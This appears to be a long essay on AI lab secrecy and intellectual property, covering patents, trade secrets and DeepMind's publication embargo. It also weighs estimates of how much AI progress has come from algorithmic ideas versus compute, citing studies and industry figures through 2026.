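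Aschenbrenner described security at the labs as dreadful. He said that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that they gossiped at parties in San Francisco, and that a Chinese lab could offer one of them $100 million. A lab planning to spend $100 million on training could reasonably pay that much to double its efficiency. But he thought the secrets could be protected, because only dozens of people needed to know how a given breakthrough worked. Trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He argued that a single AI lab might not want to slow its research by 10% for the sake of security, but that the country would be better off if every lab did.

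Aschenbrenner and Amodei admired Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged his colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research from the Nazis. After reading about Szilard, Amodei showed his "big blob of compute" document to only a few people. He still hadn't published it in 2023, though by then he thought it would no longer tell anyone anything new. Szilard, however, was dealing with a small community of physicists in wartime, whereas AI researchers change employers often and some of the best already work in China.

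Soon after Aschenbrenner made his argument, OpenAI released o1, which used roughly the kind of training method he had wanted labs to protect. Only four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei wrote had essentially replicated o1. He explained that companies had only just begun to spend money on this kind of training, so several could catch up cheaply, and he expected this to stop once spending grew. He also described DeepSeek's engineers as very talented and its efficiency gains as genuine innovations. If those engineers can find compute multipliers on their own, better security at San Francisco labs will delay DeepSeek less than Aschenbrenner hoped.

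*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a national security contest makes such a contest more likely. This is a serious problem for a policy meant to buy time for safety, because a Chinese government that believes America is racing for military dominance will probably race harder. The government response that Aschenbrenner predicted has mostly not happened. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 retrospective, Dubach found the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than the political ones, and noted that the United States had loosened its export controls.

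Amodei shares much of Aschenbrenner's concern. In 2025 he asked the American government to help companies defend themselves against industrial espionage, and said the people trying to steal their algorithmic secrets "may be succeeding". Anthropic would benefit commercially from such help, but it would also want the help if the threat were real.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever moved from the insight view to the scale view at OpenAI, and has since moved most of the way back. While he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the existing approach would go "really, really far". The notes for that interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist) — Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence*, list a chapter called "New ideas are overrated".

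He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. In November 2025 he returned to the podcast and described SSI as "squarely an age of research company". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he dated an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, with another age of research to follow. He thought more data and compute would still bring improvements, but not another leap like the earlier ones, because current models are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations.

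When the interviewer asked how to build a machine that learns as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but would not share them, explaining that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" (*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*). In August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了* that his company, SSI, had published no research in two years and that its website had long contained little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants.

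One would expect silence from someone who believes he has a rare and important idea, but also from a company with nothing else to sell. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product and no revenue, so they were mostly paying for Sutskever and whatever he knew. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total.

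SSI still cares about scale. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake in SSI and that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within a year. This is consistent with what Sutskever wrote in 2017, when he thought researchers needed large experiments to find the missing ideas.

Over ten years, Sutskever has changed his mind twice about whether ideas or compute matter more, while becoming steadily less willing to publish.

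Unlike Anthropic, SSI has not published safety research either. This may be because a paper on how it makes its models safe could also reveal how it makes them capable. According to 机器之心, the company treats safety and capability as parts of a single technical path.

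## Papers, patents and embargoes at Google and DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek built their models on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Google patented the design but does not appear to have sued anyone for using it. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, has since made it harder for scientists to publish, and many of them have left.

### Publish, patent and profit from size

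In the 2010s, Google and its large competitors patented a lot of AI research and also gave much of it away. Calvin and Leung (2020) explained in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* that giving research away helped companies hire, because good researchers wanted to work where they could publish. Apple was famous for secrecy and had trouble hiring leading machine-learning researchers, so in 2017 it started a research journal and let its staff present their work at conferences.

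Free software also attracted customers. Google gave away TensorFlow, a toolkit for building neural networks, and hoped that its users would rent Google's computers to run what they built. If compute is the expensive part of AI, a company can give away its methods and still make money by renting out compute.

Companies collected patents mainly because they feared other companies' patents. In 2013 Suzanne Michel, a senior patent lawyer at Google, compared the situation to "mutually assured destruction", because a company with thousands of patents can countersue if it is sued. Google had paid $12 billion for the phone maker Motorola in 2011, and analysts thought it mostly wanted the patents. In 2014 Google joined a brief asking the US Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get, but it kept accumulating patents. In 2023 Laura Sheridan told a Senate subcommittee on Google's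 behalf that the company had more than 62,000 patents worldwide and sought protection for many of its AI innovations (*Written Testimony of Ms. Laura Sheridan*).

A company can follow this strategy without any theory of what drives AI progress, but it has to be confident that it will profit from a published idea at least as much as its competitors do. That was a reasonable belief for Google in 2017, because it had more computers, data and users than almost anyone.

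### What Google's transformer patents cover

Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017. The paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), appeared 20 days later. The order mattered because in many countries an inventor who publishes first can no longer get a patent. In August, Uszkoreit (2017), one of the inventors, explained the design to a wider audience in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog.

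Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. The transformer uses self-attention to relate all the words to one another at once, so many processors can share the work. The main benefit of this new idea was that it made large amounts of compute more useful.

Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani* lists the first American patent, which Google received in October 2019. Google received a second in July 2020. Google (2018) also applied in Canada, where it received a patent in October 2023. In January 2024 it filed another American application on the same work. Patents normally last 20 years from filing, so the first two should run until 2038 if Google keeps paying the fees.

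A patent's claims, the numbered sentences at the end, define what its owner can stop others from doing. The original transformer had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one piece at a time. OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder. Someone answering the question *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* on the forum LessWrong therefore argued that Google's patent did not cover them.

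Google could argue that the second patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), covers GPT models. Claim 1 describes a decoder that applies self-attention to the output it has already produced. The decoder must receive a representation of the whole input, but the claim doesn't mention an encoder, and a GPT model receives a prompt and continues it. A court might disagree with Google or find the claim invalid. Google also applied for a patent specifically on decoder-only networks, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), so it may not have wanted to rely on the earlier claims.

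Google has had good reasons not to sue over its transformer patents. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own large patent collections and could sue it in return. A lawsuit would also anger researchers Google wants to hire, some of whom think that nobody should own a mathematical method. Google and DeepMind said in 2018 that they "hold patents defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others", and they seem to have kept their word on the transformer.

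Google's sister companies have been less restrained. In 2017 the self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber over patents as well as trade secrets, and Techrights (2017), a blog hostile to software patents, complained that Google's use of patents was no longer purely defensive. Patents can also deter lawsuits without being enforced, because any company considering suing Google over AI is probably using transformers itself and could be countersued.

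### Why labs prefer trade secrets

A patent gives a lab less protection for a training method than it gives a manufacturer for a machine. The lab has to explain publicly how the method works, usually 18 months after it first applies. Google's transformer application became public in November 2018, but "Attention Is All You Need" had already disclosed the same information. If a lab had kept its method secret until then, publication of the application would have revealed it.

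The lab also has to notice when someone copies the method. A manufacturer can buy a competitor's phone and take it apart, but an AI lab can't inspect the training runs in a competitor's data centre. The finished model may contain few traces of how its developer trained it, and most customers see only its answers. The transformer is unusual because companies openly say they use it, as OpenAI does in the name GPT, where the T stands for "transformer".

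Even if the lab has evidence, it might lose. The Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made broad software patents harder to defend. In 2025 a US appeals court held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that merely applying generic machine learning in a new setting doesn't qualify for a patent. An American patent also doesn't help against a developer that trains its models in China.

AI patents still rarely lead to lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026) counted more than 32,000 American patents granted in 2025 in the class that includes neural networks, up from 426 in 2008. Patents in that class led to only 53 lawsuits in 2025, roughly one for every 600 new patents. Most of the cases that reached an outcome ended in settlement, voluntary dismissal or a finding that the patent was invalid. This is not very unusual for patents. Freilich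 (2023) writes in *Patents' New Salience* that "the vast majority of patents do not matter", because their owners almost never enforce or license them.

This may be changing. *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reported in December that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had filed its third patent lawsuit against a cloud company since May. The suit accuses Microsoft of infringing a patent with a chip whose design is open source, so MIT could easily examine it. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) described a September suit in which Many Worlds 2T Innovations accuses OpenAI of infringing five patents on features that are at least partly visible to users.

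A third suit is closer to the secrets that labs care about. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported that a Texas company had sued Anthropic in November over the use of attention in training Claude. The plaintiff will have to show what Anthropic does on its own computers, and if the case gets far enough, a court could order Anthropic to disclose this to the plaintiff's lawyers. Patent lawyers, who would benefit from more litigation, told reporters to expect many more cases. Litigation did follow the spread of smartphones and Wi-Fi.

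Trade secret law lets a lab avoid publishing anything, but it protects against fewer people.

| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| **What the owner has to publish** | How the invention works | Nothing |
| **How long it lasts** | Usually 20 years from filing | As long as the secret keeps |
| **A rival who has the same idea independently** | Needs the owner's permission | Can use it freely |
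| **What the owner has to prove in court** | That the rival uses the invention | That the information was secret and someone took it improperly |

The third row matters most for AI, because several labs often work on the same problem. If two of them independently find the same compute multiplier six months apart, the first has no trade secret claim against the second.

To qualify for trade secret protection, a lab also needs reasonable security, confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and suppliers, and a clear definition of its secrets. Bloomberg Government gave the example of Applied Predictive Technologies, which lost a case against MarketDial because it had not identified its alleged secrets clearly enough. This requirement is awkward for a lab that wants as few people as possible to know how its training works, because its lawyers will want a written description.

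The biggest risk is usually an employee who leaves. An employer can sue over confidential files taken by an employee, as Waymo did when it accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking thousands before Uber bought his start-up. That case ended in a settlement. But engineers may also remember an idea, and a court then has to separate their employer's secret from their own general skill. A non-compete clause avoids this problem by barring them from working for a rival for some months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses against employees. English courts sometimes do, so DeepMind could make more use of them in London.

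### OpenAI's patents

In December 2015, before OpenAI had any patents, its launch post promised that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world", as quoted by the legal news site Mondaq. By August 2024 it had nine. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) noted that OpenAI had paid for fast examination, which got it some patents within nine or ten months. A company that wants patents only for show has little reason to hurry, and IPKat thought the obvious explanation was that OpenAI planned to enforce them or use them in bargaining.

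Two months later OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge in OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) does not protect anyone who sues OpenAI, threatens to or helps others to, or anyone who engages in "activities that harm us or our users". OpenAI could presumably apply that phrase to a careless developer or a competitor that copied its models. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought OpenAI might be preparing for suits from competitors and from firms that make their money by asserting patents.

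OpenAI gives up little with its patent pledge. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* quotes Ghosh's view that the pledge's legal force is unclear and that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, contracts and trade secrets. OpenAI was already using those protections, and patents are less effective than any of them against a rival's training methods.

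### Chatbots Google described but did not sell

After 2017 Google kept publishing research that other companies turned into products. It announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021. In April 2022 it described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. It published papers about both models but did not release their weights, and at first almost no one outside the company could use them.

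*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls Google's approach "publish-don't-deploy" and traces it to a research culture that valued scientific credit above products. That culture helped Google attract the people who invented the transformer. But Google's caution about its chatbot made commercial sense only if no competitor succeeded with the same technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gained 100 million users in two months. Advisor Perspectives (2023) was less inclined to call Google careful, since "inertia and bloat" can also slow a large company.

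If Google was worried about safety, its concern was what its own chatbot might say. Keeping LaMDA from the public prevented embarrassing answers but did little about anyone else's chatbot, because Google's papers were free to read. Anthropic did nearly the opposite a little later, when it began selling Claude but said little about how it had trained it.

### Chinchilla

In March 2022, DeepMind, then a separate lab within Google's parent company, published a result even more useful to competitors. Its researchers had trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that developers were wasting compute by making models larger much faster than they increased the amount of training text.

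The compute needed to train a transformer is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A lab with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The 2020 scaling laws from OpenAI implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind found that it should increase both equally, by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10).

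DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as it had used for an earlier model, Gopher. It had held back its description of Gopher for some time.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5 × 10^23 |
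| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on a wide range of tests. Because it was smaller, it also needed much less computation for each answer.

The Chinchilla result was a compute multiplier that could be stated in one sentence, and a competitor could use it without DeepMind's code or weights. Amodei later called this kind of result a "$100 million secret". Only labs with a lot of compute could take full advantage of it, but OpenAI was one of them. Less than a year after DeepMind published the result, Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same ratio as Chinchilla.

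DeepMind's decision makes more sense as the older industrial habit than as a consequence of the scale view, because anyone who took scaling seriously would have seen how valuable the result was. DeepMind had no chatbot on sale, its researchers expected to publish, and the paper brought them a great deal of credit.

### The six-month embargo

After ChatGPT's release, Google had more to lose by publishing its research. The company declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business, according to Fortune (2026). In a Time interview published in January 2023, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, warned that the lab might have to publish less. He complained that others, including nation states, read the research without contributing any of their own.

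Hassabis already held this belief in 2016, when he told Musk that openness might make AI more dangerous. But DeepMind published freely for most of the years that followed. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined lab became responsible for Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT.

Two years later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, so that rivals such as OpenAI could not benefit from them immediately. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

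The scientists also described restrictions that had nothing to do with protecting ideas. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind held back research that showed Google's models performing badly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A paper about ChatGPT's flaws would not have taught anyone how to train Gemini. Google might have enjoyed the publicity, but perhaps it wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which OpenAI's researchers would examine Gemini just as closely. Neither the insight view nor the scale view gives a reason to suppress such a paper, and people who use these models have an interest in reading it.

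DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. The embargo is compatible with that commitment, because a paper published six months late still contributes to research.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used it. Her worry is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence, because the embargo applied to generative AI, where Google was losing customers to rivals. DeepMind can release a free tool for biologists without helping OpenAI improve its chatbot. By 2026 Hassabis himself was saying that secrecy slows progress.

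### Did the rules drive researchers away?

If researchers insist on publishing, a lab that stops them should have trouble keeping them. DeepMind lost many people after it tightened its publication rules. A Fortune journalist wrote in June 2026 that DeepMind used to brag that nobody left. That month Noam Shazeer, the first inventor named on the transformer patents, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

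*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind made 49% of all such hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

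Other labs' figures don't fit this explanation well. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, the best ratio Nolan reported, although it publishes little capabilities research. The ratio was 5.7 to one at OpenAI, which had stopped describing its training methods two years earlier, and only three to one at Meta, which had been much more open than either.

These ratios partly measure how fast each company is growing. If a lab grows by a fraction g in a year and loses a fraction d of its staff, it has to hire enough people to cover both, so

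hires per departure = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d

According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. If all three lost 10% of their staff each year, DeepMind would hire 3.7 people per departure, OpenAI 10.7 and Anthropic 16.2. Anthropic's ratio would be more than four times DeepMind's even though both kept staff equally well. The real gap is larger, so growth probably doesn't explain all of it, but the effect of growth makes these ratios poor evidence of how researchers feel about publishing.

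Where people went is more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Someone who left mainly to publish training methods would be unlikely to have chosen Anthropic or OpenAI.

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including better pay elsewhere, poor morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic shares before those companies went public. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". Publication rules were part of that change, but DeepMind also moved researchers onto Gemini. Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left, and the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original team in one year.

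The timing doesn't settle the question either. DeepMind's ratio fell over more than three years, and the embargo became public almost two years into that period. Nolan's figures for the beginning and end of the period aren't enough to tell whether the ratio fell faster after the rules changed.

The rules could still have led some people to leave. Researchers who join Anthropic know what they are agreeing to, but many at DeepMind had joined when they could publish almost everything, and people often resent losing a freedom more than never having had it. LeCun said that talk of restricting publications was part of why he left Meta. Some DeepMind veterans started companies where they could set the rules. But people had also left when they were free to publish. All eight inventors of the transformer left Google, most of them while it was still publishing freely, and several left to build the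 products that Google had been slow to make.

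## How much progress has come from ideas and how much from compute

Google published the transformer, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, for anyone to use. How valuable those disclosures were depends on how much of AI's progress comes from ideas like these and how much from more compute. Outside researchers have tried several times to measure the two contributions, but their estimates differ a good deal, partly because labs keep many of the necessary figures secret.

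### Almost threefold a year

Most later estimates build on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which collected results from hundreds of language models dating from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell almost threefold a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

Gundlach and colleagues tested this result in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They put the total gain in efficiency that Ho's team found at 22,000-fold, over roughly a decade in which training compute grew about ten-million-fold. Because the two gains multiply, the sensible way to compare them is by their logarithms:

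log(22,000) / (log(22,000) + log(10,000,000)) ≈ 0.38

On these figures, ideas supplied a little over a third of the growth in effective compute.

The main weakness is that Ho and colleagues ran no experiments. They inferred efficiency from models that different people had built for different purposes, and the people with the most compute may also have been the best at using it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argued that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain about tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, that cut would only lower the share of progress attributed to ideas from 38% to 32%.

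### Two ideas that anyone could read

To find out which ideas had produced the gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older kind of network, but the measured figure was only 7.9. A lab that keeps ten small improvements secret may therefore have less of an advantage than multiplying their gains would suggest.

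The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage over it grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times less. By extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM. The move to transformers contributed 352-fold and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and text another 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale:

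log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

All the other changes they counted contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

This is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many, so a small error in the slope would make a large difference by 2023. The calculation also assumes that developers followed OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size until Chinchilla corrected it, and nobody knows how many did.

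Google and DeepMind published both of these ideas, so the researchers' result shows that two of the most valuable ideas in the field were free to read until 2023. The labs could still have valuable secrets, since the researchers could test only ideas they knew about.

Gundlach and colleagues left improvements in training data out of the total because they thought existing estimates were too uncertain. This may have been a big omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with various combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, while better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

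Patel and Han warned against reading too much into this. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also thought the main benefit of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure. But if data is even half as important as their figures suggest, a lab could have a big advantage from years of filtering and cleaning it, and a rival would have no single idea to copy.

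### Differences between developers

A lab's secrets are valuable only if they let it get more from its compute than other labs do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and calculated training compute from the model's size and the amount of text. They then fitted an equation of the form

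score (transformed) = constant + b × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures methods that everyone had learned by a given date. The developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others, and the remainder is specific to each model.

Compute accounted for most of the progress at the frontier. The best models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, and the share rose over the period.

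Among smaller models, the most efficient developer, Microsoft, was about 61 times as efficient as the small developers that served as the baseline. Several details weaken this as evidence of valuable secrets. DeepSeek, whose engineering Amodei had praised, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. The estimates of developer efficiency also include the effects of fine-tuning and training on a larger model's answers, which can raise an exam score without necessarily helping anyone build a frontier model.

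The study's conclusion about the frontier depends on models whose developers don't disclose their size. One of these is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the study's last period, so its compute had to be estimated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, put models that had taken different tests on a common scale of ability and found that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Their 2024 paper measured how well models predict text, which misses most gains from later stages of training, so part of the difference between the two estimates may be progress that the older method could not detect. The newer method relies on figures for training compute, which are guesses for many of the best models.

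### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, two of the researchers who had worked out OpenAI's scaling laws said that ideas had become a larger source of progress than compute. One of them, Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms. Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the compute used to train them had typically been too high.

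Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said much the same on the day Kaplan's post appeared. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that disclosing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the matter too important to keep secret. He also said Anthropic believed its training was more efficient than its competitors'.

That belief is flattering to Anthropic, and McCandlish conceded that the company couldn't see other developers' figures. But he used it to support a policy that would be inconvenient for Anthropic and that he expected to affect it more than most. Since June, the company had recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26.

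*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reported a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The word "most" still allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan knows what Anthropic spent, so his statement is good evidence about Claude but weaker evidence about the whole industry.

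If outsiders overestimate a model's training compute, they will credit compute with too much of its performance. They can use the model's test results to roughly estimate its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. If their figure for training compute is three times too high, their figure for efficiency will therefore be three times too low.

Suppose an old model used 10^25 operations, and a new one performs as well as the old method would with 3 × 10^27. Outsiders think the new model used 3 × 10^26 operations, but it really used 10^26.

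| | Outsiders' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth in training compute** | 30-fold | 10-fold |
| **Gain in efficiency** | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| **Compute's share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale** | 60% | 40% |

A threefold error is enough to reverse the answer. If outsiders had overestimated the old model's compute threefold as well, though, they would have estimated the growth in compute correctly. They would still have underestimated the lab's efficiency, because they would have attributed its secret advantage to extra compute. Random errors, with some estimates too high and others too low, make the relation between compute and performance look weaker than it is, so a regression will tend to underestimate compute's contribution.

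The finding from Mertens and colleagues could hold despite a fairly large error in the estimate of compute growth. Leaving aside differences among developers and individual models, compute grew 5,000-fold and shared methods brought a 7.5-fold gain, so compute accounts for 81% of the total. If compute had grown only 500-fold and efficiency had made up the difference, compute would still account for 59%.

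Their data also stop in March 2025, and Kaplan was writing about models released later. They estimate that GPT-4.5 was fairly inefficient by OpenAI's standards, so it makes progress look especially dependent on compute. Both results could be right if labs got most of their gains from compute until early 2025 and more from methods afterwards.

### Ideas that look like compute, and compute that looks like ideas

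Even perfect figures would not cleanly separate the contributions of ideas and compute. As companies connect more and faster chips, engineers have to work hard to keep them all busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if a company uses the same percentage of its chips' capacity as last year, but on bigger training runs, an outsider will record a large increase in compute and no progress in methods. The engineers may have needed many good ideas to make that increase possible.

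The opposite mistake happens when a method works better at a larger scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it records an efficiency gain of about 3.3. But with the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, the new methods would only match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. The rest of the recorded gain comes from having more compute. Davidson thinks this bias is usually small, because labs probably measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

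A lab can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model then looks very efficient because nobody counts the compute used to train the large model.

Reinforcement learning is the most important case. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, well above GPT-4.5's 137, even though GPT-4.5 had done better in pretraining. Anthropic tested some of these models under different conditions, so small differences may not mean much.

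Labs got these gains by using reinforcement learning in a new way to build reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, a change that began roughly when these models arrived. But OpenAI's announcement of o1 had shown that reinforcement learning also works better with more compute. This use of reinforcement learning can therefore be seen as the idea that restarted progress or as a second thing to scale, depending on whether one holds the insight view or the scale view.

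Cotra and colleagues calculated that the loss in OpenAI's 2026 chart fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The chart plots loss against the date of each model, so a competitor can't tell from it whether the faster fall came from a better method or a bigger training run.

### What it costs to find an idea

Sutskever argued in 2017 that researchers needed large computers to find the missing ideas. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, has since estimated how large those computers need to be. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute in the experiments that each original paper described.

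The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. A training run of 10^26 operations uses 2.5 million times as many. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to develop, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 even if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

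But the compute used to develop the other innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments. If the trend continued, a typical innovation that needed training experiments would take 10^24 operations by 2028, more than Chinchilla took to train.

These figures are too low, as Barnett acknowledged. Papers rarely describe failed experiments, and someone else often has to check that an idea still works in a large model. Barnett also had to leave out everything that closed labs discovered and kept secret. His figures fit the insight view, in which a small group can have a very good idea, but they are weaker evidence on whether that group could tell how good the idea was. In another of Davidson's invented examples, an idea gives a 1.1-fold gain at university scale and a fourfold gain at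 a big lab's scale. A university that saw only the smaller gain might reasonably drop the idea.

This helps explain how Kaplan could credit algorithms with most recent progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate and each chip costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic presumably used much of the remainder to serve customers, but it could also afford many experiments.

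### When AI does the research

A lab that wanted more ideas once had to hire more researchers, but it can now also use compute to generate some. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of research judgment based on 129 moments when a researcher at the company, working with Claude, had taken a detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. The model's step was judged better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% for its best in April 2026. This shows that Claude's judgment is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement.

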